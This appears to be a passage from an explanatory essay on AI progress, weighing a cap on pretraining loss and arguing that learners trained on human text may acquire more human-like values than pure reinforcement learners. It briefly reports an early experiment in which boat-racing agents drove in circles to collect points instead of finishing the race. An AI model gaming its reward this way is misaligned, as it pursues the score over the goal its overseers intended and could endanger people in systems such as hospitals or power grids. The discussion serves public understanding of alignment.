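It would also be hard to slow progress by limiting one part of the method. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on levels of pretraining loss and not go past each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in a limit based on loss. Lorica explains that such a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. If Ivanov's estimate applies to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. An agreement has to cover more routes when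 more of them lead to the same ability.

### Why the choice of learner matters for safety

Learners that become equally capable may still acquire different values, even if they converge on the same predictions. Training to predict the world corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions. It doesn't correct goals in the same way, since two systems can agree about what an action will do and disagree about whether to take it.

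Marblestone thinks that language models have an advantage over systems that learn everything from their own rewards. Language models train on an enormous sample of human writing and seem to pick up an approximation of human values, which developers can then adjust. A system that learned only from rewards would lack that starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. A similar mistake would be dangerous in a system that managed a hospital or a power grid.

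Marblestone says the industry may have "dodged a bullet" by first commercialising models trained on human text. This is a judgement rather than a measured result, and he doesn't think alignment is solved for language models. Reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of their training, so they may gradually lose some of the advantage of training on human text.

If several learners could reach the same ability, developers could choose among them partly on safety, and it may be worth spending more on one that learns from human text. But a company that found a more data-efficient learner would have a strong competitive reason to switch, even if the company knew much less about the goals that learner would acquire.
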